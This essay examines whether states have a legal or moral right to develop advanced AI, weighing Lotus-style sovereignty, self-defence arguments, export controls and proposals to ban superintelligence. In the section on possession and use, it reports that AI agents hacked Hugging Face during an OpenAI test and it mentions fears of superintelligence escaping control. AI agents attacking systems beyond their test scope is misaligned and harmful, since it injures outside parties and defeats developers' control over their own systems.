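# Do states have a right to develop advanced AI, and does their part in international agreements rest on it?

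## What a state's right to develop a technology could mean

Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether every state has a right to develop advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones that developers are trying to build. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed that all countries have a right to choose their own path of AI development, in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). In November the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). US President Donald Trump spoke only for his own country when he told the UN General Assembly in September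 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Some campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a statement calling for such a ban, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back a ban, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

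Some of these positions are compatible, even though they look like a plain yes and a plain no. Someone could hold that Barbados may train a model for its own schools and courts, that nobody owes Barbados the chips to do it, and that no state may build superintelligence. Whether two parties disagree depends on what each means by "right" and which activity each has in mind.

### Four senses of "right"

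The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations, and then drew conclusions that only one of those relations supported. It is easy to make the same mistake when arguing about whether states have a right to develop AI.

The weakest kind of right is a liberty. A state has a liberty to do something when it has no duty to refrain, but a liberty alone puts no duty on anyone else. Two people who spot a banknote on the pavement are each at liberty to pick it up, and whoever gets there first does not wrong the other. Likewise, if no rule of international law forbids Barbados to train a large language model, it may train one. But chip-making countries may legally decline to sell it processors, and a richer country may legally hire away its engineers, unless they have promised otherwise.

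A claim-right is stronger because it puts a duty on somebody else, often only a duty not to interfere. States disagree, for example, about whether a foreign intelligence service violates a state's rights if it breaks into a data centre there and copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) without disrupting anything. The law professor Masahiro Kurosaki writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access by a state unlawful, whatever its effects. Most Western states call an intrusion a breach of sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, lost functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, and silently copying weights causes none of these. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

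The answer affects how a state may respond. If one state violates another's claim-right, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that has suffered a setback but no violation of its rights is normally limited to unfriendly but lawful acts, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats.

Some governments want access or help as well as freedom from interference, and a claim-right to these would oblige others to provide them. On 12 June 2026 the US government moved to block people not resident in the United States from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, and the company suspended access to them worldwide. Tao and Sun (2026) report this in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, citing Reuters. If other states had a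 claim-right to use frontier models, the American move would have wronged them. European lawmakers responded by renewing their calls for digital independence from the United States, which is the natural remedy if they have no such claim to enforce. The BRICS group of emerging economies called for wider access to AI resources in its New Delhi Declaration of September 2026, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*, but calling for access does not establish a right to it.

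A right can also be moral, resting on fairness or need whether or not any law recognises it. Mottley's remark in Bridgetown is best read as a moral claim, since she spoke of what every country *should* have. The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding commitments (Berliner Zeitung, *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*), so it created no legal duties. An act can also be legal but morally wrong. A signatory of the 2025 statement can accept that no law yet stops a state from building superintelligence (hence the call for a law) and still think that building it now would be wrong.

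So a state can have the liberty and none of the rest. For example, the United States under President Biden adopted a rule that put advanced model weights under export control, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. Until Washington rescinded it in May 2025, as Kurosaki notes, the rule meant that most countries could not count on getting an American model, but it took away nobody's liberty to train a model. Conversely, a state that has promised by treaty not to build some kind of AI has given up a liberty, but it may keep every claim it had against foreign intruders in its data centres.

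### Four activities

"Developing AI" is an equally loose term that can mean using AI, training models at home, building military AI or building superintelligence, and governments switch between these meanings. On 6 July 2026 China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said that digital sovereignty means a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This customer's right protects a buyer from a third country's pressure to buy elsewhere, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will sell. The position paper that the ministry published about two weeks later kept this right and added a much broader one, the right to choose one's path of technological development.

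Uppsala University (2026) sets out why a mid-sized economy that can buy AI might still want to build it. A state that adopts foreign frontier systems depends on whoever controls them, and could have its service restricted, be denied the best capabilities or have its data stolen. A state that holds back to avoid this dependence may fall behind economically and militarily, perhaps permanently. Uppsala University proposes that such states pool computing power, energy, talent and data to train competitive models together.

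Training at home can mean adapting an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, to a country's own languages and laws. It can also mean training a frontier system from scratch, at much greater cost. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a small state can train its own model without competing at the frontier. The technical universities in Lausanne and Zurich developed it and released its weights, data and methods.

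Governments already treat military AI as a separate subject. The Bridgetown summit left it out. Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, in separate talks in Geneva that they have extended only to 2028, Berliner Zeitung reports. People who want to ban superintelligence also treat it as separate from other AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, says that humanity can build controllable AI tools for science and medicine and that governments must halt the most dangerous capabilities. Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less clear by proposing to call all AI "super intelligence", which would make a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on chatbots. The arguments about a ban concern superintelligence in the narrower sense.

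A right to one of these activities does not imply a right to the next. A state could have a right to buy medicines but not to manufacture them, or to manufacture them but not to culture smallpox. A reason that justifies one activity may also fail to justify another. Better clinics are a good reason for a country to use AI, and perhaps to train a model that works in its languages, but not to build an autonomous weapon. National defence may justify the weapon, but the claim that it also justifies a system its own builders might be unable to control needs a separate argument. In practice the activities overlap, since a general-purpose model that drafts lesson plans may also help to plan a cyberattack. The overlap makes any line between them hard to enforce, but a right to use AI for teaching still does not include a right to use it for attacks.

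### What "sovereign AI" bundles together

Governments tend to press all these claims under the name of "sovereign AI" or "AI sovereignty", which writers define differently. Kurosaki treats it as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems free from foreign dependence or manipulation. Chen's definition, in *AI Sovereignty*, includes each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws and values. Most countries have that right but lack the capacity. A country can also build the capacity without asking whether it has a right to, so the number of countries trying is little evidence of such a right. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 initiatives to build AI capabilities independent of foreign control, according to a Center for a New American Security count that Kurosaki cites.

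The most useful division comes from Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace. He separates three things:

- Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over computing power, data centres and cloud services.
- Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier-class models domestically.
- Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content.

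Stauffacher thinks that control over infrastructure is mostly about resilience and is easy to reconcile with international cooperation. He gives the example of hostilities in the Gulf in June 2026, when attacks on large data centres caused outages in banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Capability sovereignty worries him more, because countries that compete to train the strongest models lose some of their incentive to accept outside safety constraints. Separate national rules are the most direct source of regulatory fragmentation.

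The division helps because people often use an argument for one kind of sovereignty to support another. The Gulf outages give a country good reason to want servers on its own soil, or at least spread over several places, but little reason to train a frontier model. Stauffacher adds that adapting open models gives a country most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost. This is plausible for farming, health and public administration, and nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. Adapting open models is a weaker answer to the Uppsala worry about military standing, because a second-best model may not be good enough for that purpose.

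### Sovereignty, treaties and custom

The slogan draws on the older legal idea of sovereignty, which means that each state has the highest authority on its own territory and no state is the legal superior of another. There is no world parliament that can pass a law against an AI system. But sovereignty has limits, because every other state is sovereign too and states owe one another duties. One is to take care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm abroad. Most of these duties come from treaties or custom.

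A treaty binds only the states that accept it. *Stop The AI Race*, on enikos.gr, reports that about 150 people demonstrated outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco in November 2026 for a treaty between the United States and China that would ban superintelligence. Under such a treaty, every other state would keep whatever liberty it already had to develop superintelligence, though it might come under heavy pressure not to do so.

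Customary law binds even states that never signed a treaty, apart from those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. It arises when states follow a practice consistently because they believe the law requires it. The conduct of the states most affected counts for a great deal, and custom is not decided by majority vote. Aguirre reports that in September 2026 Finland and Norway brought together a group of 22 states to declare that humans must keep control of AI. That is too few of the UN's 193 members to create a custom, especially for a technology that a handful of countries dominate. Kurosaki's view that custom is moving towards the French and African position on intrusions calls for the same caution, since states with some of the strongest cyber forces have not accepted that position.

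Customary law also explains why diplomats argue over the word "right". In a passage that Kurosaki relies on, the International Court of Justice held in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986 that a state weakens a customary rule by claiming it was entitled to act as it did, not merely by breaking the rule. A government that openly builds a dangerous system and claims a right to do so therefore gradually weakens a rule against it, while one that builds the system in secret and denies it does not.

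### Having a weapon and using it

The law can forbid states to use a weapon without forbidding them to possess it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but states went on stockpiling gas for decades. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbade its parties to develop, produce or keep it. Whether a state has a right to possess something is therefore a separate question from whether it has a right to use it, and for most weapons the question of use is more urgent.

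This distinction is harder to apply to advanced AI. People who fear superintelligence worry that it would escape control and cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. They therefore want to prohibit *development*, and a ban on use would not satisfy them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, a small precedent that Aguirre cites. Nobody had used the agents as a weapon against the company, and outsiders were harmed while the developer was still testing. The incident is evidence that development alone can harm others, but campaigners need other grounds to show that the harm would be catastrophic.

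Campaigners and diplomats both use the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which governs possession, as their model. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Its other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV and commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

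In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI, proposed a draft agreement along the lines of the NPT, according to enikos.gr. Stauffacher wants to borrow the treaty's bargain, in which states accept restrictions in exchange for shared technology. Anyone pursuing either proposal has to answer two questions. Is there a right to develop advanced AI, and if so, in what sense and for which activities? And does a state's membership in international agreements on AI rest on such a right, or can a country that will never train a frontier model, and claims no right to, join simply because it would suffer the consequences too?

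## The case that every state is free to develop advanced AI

No treaty in force generally forbids states to train advanced AI models. The conclusion that every state is free to do so also depends on the premise that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. Lawyers usually trace this premise to the 1927 *Lotus* case, which arose from a collision at sea.

### The Lotus and Nicaragua judgments

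On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* ran into the Turkish steamship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and sank it, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. The two governments took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, as *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). France argued that only French courts could try Demons and asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation. Turkey replied that no principle of international law barred the prosecution. Much therefore depended on whether Turkey had to show a rule permitting the prosecution or France had to show one prohibiting it.

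The judges divided six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority reasoned that the rules binding states come from the free will of states, and concluded that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Lawyers also call this the residual principle of sovereignty because, as 和仁 (2026) explains in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, each state's sovereignty fills the gap where international law contains neither a prohibition nor a permission. On this reasoning, Barbados needs nobody's permission to train a model, and anyone who objects has to identify a rule that binds Barbados.

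The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about weapons in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had tried to justify its actions against Nicaragua partly by complaining that the country was arming itself excessively. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. In paragraph 269 it said that nothing limits a sovereign state's level of armaments "other than such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned", by treaty or otherwise, and that this holds for all states without exception.

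Put together, the legal case runs as follows:

1. A state may do anything that no rule of international law forbids it to do.
2. Where armaments are concerned, the only rules that count are ones the state has accepted.
3. No state has accepted a rule against developing advanced AI.
4. So every state is free to develop advanced AI, for military as well as civilian purposes.

The third step is true only of AI development in general, since states that have joined the conventions on biological and chemical weapons may not develop those weapons, with or without AI. The second step is also limited. A general-purpose model with mostly civilian uses is hardly an armament, so for most AI the case rests on Lotus alone.

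### What the freedom leaves out

The lack of a rule against training an AI model makes training one lawful, but this gives states only a liberty, not a right under international law. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 2010, when the UN General Assembly asked it whether Kosovo's declaration of independence had broken international law. The Court answered that it had not, and added that an act can be lawful without being the exercise of a right that international law confers.

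The Lotus judges did recognise one protection, which is that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it (reproduced in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, a digest of the judgment on swarb.co.uk). Without such a rule, a foreign government could not send its police to close a data centre in Barbados. But the same protection covers any other business there, so it is not a right to develop AI.

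Neither judgment gives anyone a right to chips, models or training, and the Nicaragua judgment weighs against such a right. Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. The Court held that none of this economic pressure breached the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It found the embargo unlawful only because it breached a commercial treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

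A government that relies on Lotus to justify training its models must accept that the United States can rely on it to withhold processors. A duty to sell them would restrict American independence, and Lotus holds that such restrictions cannot be presumed. A state that objects therefore needs a treaty to rely on. In December 2022, China challenged American controls on chip exports under the World Trade Organization's agreements, which generally forbid members to restrict exports. The United States replied that the controls fall under the agreements' exception for national security.

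### China's claim to equal rights

China's government argues that states should have more than a liberty to develop AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) proposes that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supply-chain barriers created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

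The ministry did not name the United States or its export controls, but they were clearly the target, since President Xi Jinping presented the initiative the day after Washington tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese state media have since been more explicit. In December 2025 the United States and six partners, including Japan and Britain, signed the Pax Silica Declaration on a trusted supply chain for AI. *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, responded by accusing "some countries" of forming exclusive blocs and abusing export controls. It said these measures were widely seen as attempts to hold back China and developing countries. National security is the usual justification for such controls, and in July 2026 Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according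 to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

On 26 October 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, went further. In the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026), he says that every country "has the right to possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". In the Chinese transcript, *2026年10月26日外交部发言人郭嘉昆主持例行记者会* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026), he does not use the word "right" in this sentence, but says that all countries *should obtain* (应该获得) these capabilities. The English transcript alone may therefore not be enough to prove that China asserted a legal right.

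In either language this goes beyond Lotus. A country with no processors, few engineers and an unreliable power supply is free to train a model but lacks the capability. If it has a right to the capability, somebody must have a duty to help it, or at least to stop obstructing it. Guo did not say who has that duty, and he presented China's own help as a "global public good" provided by a responsible major country, which sounds voluntary rather than obligatory. The help is modest so far. In July Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Neither would enable a country to train a frontier model, and Guo left "foundational capabilities" undefined, so it is unclear whether he meant that countries should be able to train one.

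Guo also described access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. As recently as 19 August, another spokesman, Lin Jian, had repeated the ministry's narrower claim that all countries have the right to choose their AI partners, as *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) reports. A right to independent capabilities, if honoured, would eventually let customers of Chinese models do without them.

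### Sovereignty in the Security Council

The difference between a liberty and a claim to access came up at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, when France convened a meeting on AI and international security. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He was repeating Trump's phrase from the day before, and by superintelligence he meant frontier AI. According to *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, Kratsios said American legislators would regulate for the American people and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He also recommended "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity".

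Kratsios was defending a freedom to build frontier systems that he was willing to grant to everyone, not only Americans. He did not say that anyone must help others build them, and he saw the prospect of a global authority that could limit this freedom as a threat to it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that certain major powers were using monopoly to keep their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony", the news agency dpa-AFX reports. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

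Russia's deputy representative sided with neither on access, at least according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He said that reducing the risks of AI begins with keeping it under human control, and that each state should decide on the controls nationally. He also said that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus lets any participant block a rule it dislikes, so in practice it protects national freedom about as well as the American refusal does, while letting talks continue. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, instead urged governments to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

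The United States and China both appeal to sovereignty, and both could accept every step of the Lotus argument, but they disagree about the sale of chips and models across borders. In the American view, a sovereign state decides both what happens on its territory and what leaves it, so refusing to sell wrongs nobody. In the Chinese view, a state that uses its hold on the supply chain to keep others from developing AI fails to respect those states' sovereignty. China's complaint is strongest where American rules cover processors that foreign companies make abroad with American tools. Even here, Lotus is hard for China to rely on, because the Court left states wide discretion to apply their laws to conduct abroad, as long as they do not enforce them there.

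Both governments also find it hard to follow their own principle. Lin was answering a question about reports that Washington planned to warn countries that had signed an American statement on AI not to join initiatives with incompatible requirements. If the reports are right, the United States would be pressuring other countries over a decision it says is theirs to make. China restricts exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for much advanced electronics.

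Fu's phrase "shared asset" is also hard to use in support of national freedom. States have treated the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind since the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, and an international authority decides who may mine them and on what terms. If AI belonged to humanity in this sense, states would have less freedom to develop it. China can accept some limits of this kind. Its Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative supported discussions in the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The United States rejects the institution, and this disagreement is larger than the one about the word "right".

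### The equality argument

The moral case for a right to develop AI often starts from the complaint that it is unfair for the countries that developed the technology first to keep it to themselves. In June 2026 China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A month later, Xi warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI.

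India made the best-known version of this complaint about nuclear weapons. After its tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The parties to the NPT had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which Singh thought made its division between five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else permanent. The five still relied on nuclear deterrence for their own security, and Singh asked why it would not work for India too. He thought that the powers should either disarm together or accept that others were entitled to the same security. India was not a party to the treaty, so its tests did not violate it.

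The argument is that states are legally equal, so a rule that allows some of them to have a technology and forbids it to others needs a reason that distinguishes the two groups. Having developed the technology first is not such a reason, because testing its first nuclear device in 1964 did not make a country more trustworthy than one that first tested in 1974.

I find no flaw in this as far as it goes, but it does not go as far as a right to develop.

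A ban that applies to everyone also treats states equally, and Singh himself wrote that India would have preferred all the nuclear powers to disarm. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence everywhere can therefore accept the whole equality argument.

There may also be a reason to limit nuclear weapons to a few states that does not depend on what those states deserve. If each additional holder makes an accident or a war more likely, then five holders are safer than fifty, however the five gained their position. A country in India's position can answer that the five endanger it too, and that they are asking it to forgo weapons for the sake of safety when they will not give up their own. Whether having fewer developers would also make AI safer depends on how the risk grows with their number, and the appeal to equality does not help to settle that.

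"Apartheid" is also a poor description of the present situation in AI. No treaty allows some states to develop advanced AI and forbids others, and Kratsios told other countries to build up their own capacity. The inequality comes from money, talent and export controls. The charge would fit much better if a future treaty let the countries with frontier laboratories continue and barred the rest from advancing further. If states are equal regardless of their social system, North Korea has the same right to develop advanced AI as Norway, an implication that defenders of equality between states seldom discuss.

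### The right to development

Developing countries have a second argument, based on need. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. The Assembly declared development a human right of every person and all peoples. It also said states have the right and the duty to make national development policies for the benefit of their whole population, and that they should cooperate to promote development.

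The United States cast the only vote against the declaration. It has long objected that human rights belong to individuals, not governments, and it has resisted any legal duty to transfer resources. The declaration does not bind states, and its supporters have been trying to replace it with a covenant that would bind those that ratify it. The UN Human Rights Council sent a draft to the General Assembly in 2023.

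The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, applied the right to development to AI in a submission to a UN expert body, *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). It wants developing countries to keep "policy space", the freedom to write AI rules that suit local needs. It also wants mechanisms for transferring technology to them without intellectual-property barriers or restrictive conditions on how they use it. The second demand goes well beyond a liberty to develop AI, and it conflicts directly with export controls, since suppliers use such conditions to keep civilian technology out of weapons programmes.

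The South Centre's demands are more ambitious than its examples, none of which requires a frontier model. Health workers are piloting small, cheap AI applications for maternal care on remote Pacific islands and for tuberculosis screening on mobile phones in India, often without broadband. Developers in Peru have made voice-based diagnostic tools in indigenous languages. People's Daily cites an International Monetary Fund working paper projecting that growth gains from AI in rich countries could be more than double those in low-income ones. That is a good reason to spread the use of AI, but it does little to show who should train the most capable systems.

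The argument from development supports a right to build AI only if access alone is insecure. That premise has some support, since Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 that their access was insecure. But a downloaded open model is secure enough for a clinic, so the argument supports a frontier programme only where a less capable system would not be enough. The right also has limits. The South Centre wants governments to regulate high-risk public-sector systems strictly, and to prohibit them if they cannot guarantee compliance with human rights law.

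### How a state can lose the liberty

Shipping countries disliked foreign courts trying their officers, so they reversed Turkey's 1927 victory by treaty, first in 1952 and later in the Convention on the Law of the Sea. After a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may now prosecute the officer. States can agree to give up a freedom to develop AI in the same way.

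States that want to restrict another country's AI development may not need a treaty on AI. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and in 2006 the Council used this power to order North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. The Council could in principle order a country to stop training a model, though not the United States, China or Russia, since each of them can veto such an order.

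Duties to other states also limit this liberty, above all the duty to prevent significant harm abroad. The Lotus presumption of freedom gives a state little defence against these duties. It exists to protect the independence of states, and if a system trained in one country can shut down hospitals in another, the independence of both is at stake. Presuming in the developer's favour would then put its independence ahead of its neighbour's. Lawyers have in any case become more critical of the judgment, which Serdy (2026) says now meets "near-universal disapproval".

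China's declarations cannot turn the liberty into a stronger right. A government can sometimes bind itself by a public statement, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But such a statement binds only the state that makes it, so no Chinese statement can oblige an American company to sell a chip. The state must also intend to be bound. Premier Li Qiang said at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that China would promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026), but this is too vague for any country to enforce against China.

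Defenders of the liberty can concede nearly all of this. A freedom that a treaty could end is still a freedom until states conclude the treaty, and nobody has yet identified a rule against developing advanced AI. Abandoning Lotus would mean that the law's silence no longer counts as permission, but it would not turn that silence into a prohibition, so objectors would still have to find a rule. Defenders can add that the duty to prevent harm requires care, which is normally compatible with going ahead. For example, states run nuclear reactors close to their borders under the same duty.

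This is a sound reply to anyone who says that states already break international law merely by training frontier models, but a weak one to campaigners who want a new law. Something being legal today is no reason to keep it legal, and other states later changed the rule that had put Turkey within its rights in 1926.

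## The case that self-defence gives states a right to advanced AI

States could end their liberty to develop advanced AI by agreeing to a rule against it. A right derived from self-defence would be harder to remove, because the UN Charter describes self-defence as an "inherent" right, one that states did not acquire by signing the Charter. A government that wants to justify its AI programme in this way needs four premises:

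1. A state may defend itself against attack.
2. A right to an end carries a right to the means needed for that end.
3. Advanced AI is becoming one of the means that states need for their defence.
4. A state does not wrong third parties merely by having advanced AI.

If all four are true, every state has a right to advanced AI, and a state that signed a treaty against it would give up part of its right to defend itself.

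Lawyers accept that states may defend themselves, though some philosophers doubt that states have this right in the way that people do. The premise that this right includes a right to the means of self-defence is harder to defend. A man with failing kidneys has a right to life, but no right to his neighbour's kidney, even if he will die without it. Defenders of the argument have to explain why a state's claim to weapons, and to advanced AI in particular, is different from the man's claim to the kidney.

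### Article 51 of the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, and Article 51 is the main exception. It preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain international peace and security. "Collective" means that other states may help the victim, which is the legal basis of alliances such as NATO.

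Article 51 of the UN Charter permits states to use force in self-defence, but it does not give them a right to own anything. A state that trains a model in peacetime uses no force, so it needs no exception to the ban on force. A treaty could end its freedom to train the model without affecting Article 51. States that have renounced nuclear, biological or chemical weapons by treaty may still defend themselves with force if attacked.

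A defender of the argument can answer that governments kept the right to withdraw from arms treaties. A party to the NPT may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions have similar clauses. So governments did think that their security might one day require these weapons. But they would not have needed to negotiate withdrawal clauses if self-defence already entitled them to the weapons whatever they had signed.

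### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The best legal support for the premise about means comes from the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996). The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court wrote that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival", and therefore of a state's right to resort to self-defence when its survival is at stake.

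The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether doing so would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's very survival was at stake, according to its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, broke the tie in its favour.

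The Court split seven to seven, but the judges who voted no did so for opposing reasons. Three of them wanted to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Others, such as the American Stephen Schwebel, thought that their use could sometimes be lawful, and criticised the Court for failing to decide. In November 1996 a member of the Irish parliament simplified the result, asking what the government had done to enforce the Court's finding that nuclear weapons were illegal. The government replied that the Court had left open whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence (Oireachtas, 1996).

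One of the judges in Bedjaoui's group, Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany, came close to endorsing the premise about means. He wrote in a separate opinion that if nuclear weapons were a victim's last means of defending itself, denying it those weapons could amount to denying it self-defence. This is a serious argument, and the Court did not refute it. But Fleischhauer was describing a state already under attack with no other means of defence, and very few governments could give that as their reason for training a frontier model.

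The Court also applied two tests from customary law. Force used in self-defence must be necessary to answer the attack and proportionate to it. The Court thought that proportionality does not exclude nuclear weapons in every case, but that any use must also comply with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others who are not fighting. Both tests compare a particular use of force with an attack, so nobody can apply them to a model that a state trains in peacetime. A government that says its model is for self-defence is therefore making a promise about how it will use the model, and other states have to decide whether to believe it.

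According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges found unanimously that neither custom nor treaty specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They also found unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The Court therefore recognised both a right to survival and a duty to negotiate away the weapons that several governments believed their survival depended on.

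This duty rests on Article VI of the NPT, and no treaty contains anything like it for AI. It also concerns disarmament by agreement, so it does not oblige a state to disarm while its rivals stay armed. The duty has been hard to enforce. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan over it, the Court dismissed the cases in 2016 without examining whether the three states had negotiated. A government can accept all this and still insist on developing advanced AI for as long as its rivals do. But it would be hard to argue from the 1996 opinion that self-defence entitles a state to refuse even to discuss mutual limits.

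### Conventional arms

For conventional weapons, governments have come closer to recognising a right to the means of defence. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013 to regulate international sales of these weapons. According to *Arms Trade Treaty*, the United Nations' history of the negotiations, countries that import their weapons had wanted more clarity about their ability to choose a "defence mix" for their self-defence.

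The principles in the preamble of the Arms Trade Treaty begin with "the inherent right of all States to individual or collective self-defence" (Government of Canada copy). A later principle calls for respect for "the legitimate interests of States to acquire conventional arms" to exercise that right (International Committee of the Red Cross copy). The treaty therefore links acquiring weapons to self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter does not do.

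However, they wrote of a "right" to self-defence but only of "interests" in acquiring the arms. *The Preamble*, a chapter in a commentary on the treaty, goes further and interprets the treaty as acknowledging that all states have a right to develop, acquire and keep conventional arms for self-defence. Even on this broader reading, states must follow international law when they exercise the right.

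The rest of the treaty supports the more cautious reading. An exporting country must refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or for attacks on civilians, even if the buyer sincerely invokes self-defence. Iran objected that this would make importing countries depend on the subjective judgement of exporters, and in March 2013 it joined North Korea and Syria in blocking the consensus that the negotiating conference needed. The treaty does have the effect Iran described, but most governments still voted for it.

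The treaty covers tanks, combat aircraft, missiles, small arms and a few other categories, but not AI models or processors. One could extend the preamble by analogy to the software that guides an air-defence missile, since a state buys the software and the missile for the same reason and can use both within the laws of war. The analogy is much weaker for a general-purpose model whose developers discover its abilities only after training it.

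### What gun owners and states have in common

Philosophers have debated the same inference, from a right of defence to a right to a weapon, in arguing about private gun ownership. Michael Huemer defends it in "Is There a Right to Own a Gun?" (2003). He imagines a killer who breaks into a house. In one version, an accomplice holds the victim down while the killer stabs him. In another, the victim has a gun within reach, but the accomplice runs off with it and the killer stabs the victim. Huemer thinks the accomplice acts about as badly in both versions. He concludes that depriving people of a means of defence violates their right to defend themselves, and that a government that bans guns resembles the accomplice who takes the gun. In his view the right is not absolute, but a ban would be justified only if it saved many times more lives than were lost because of it.

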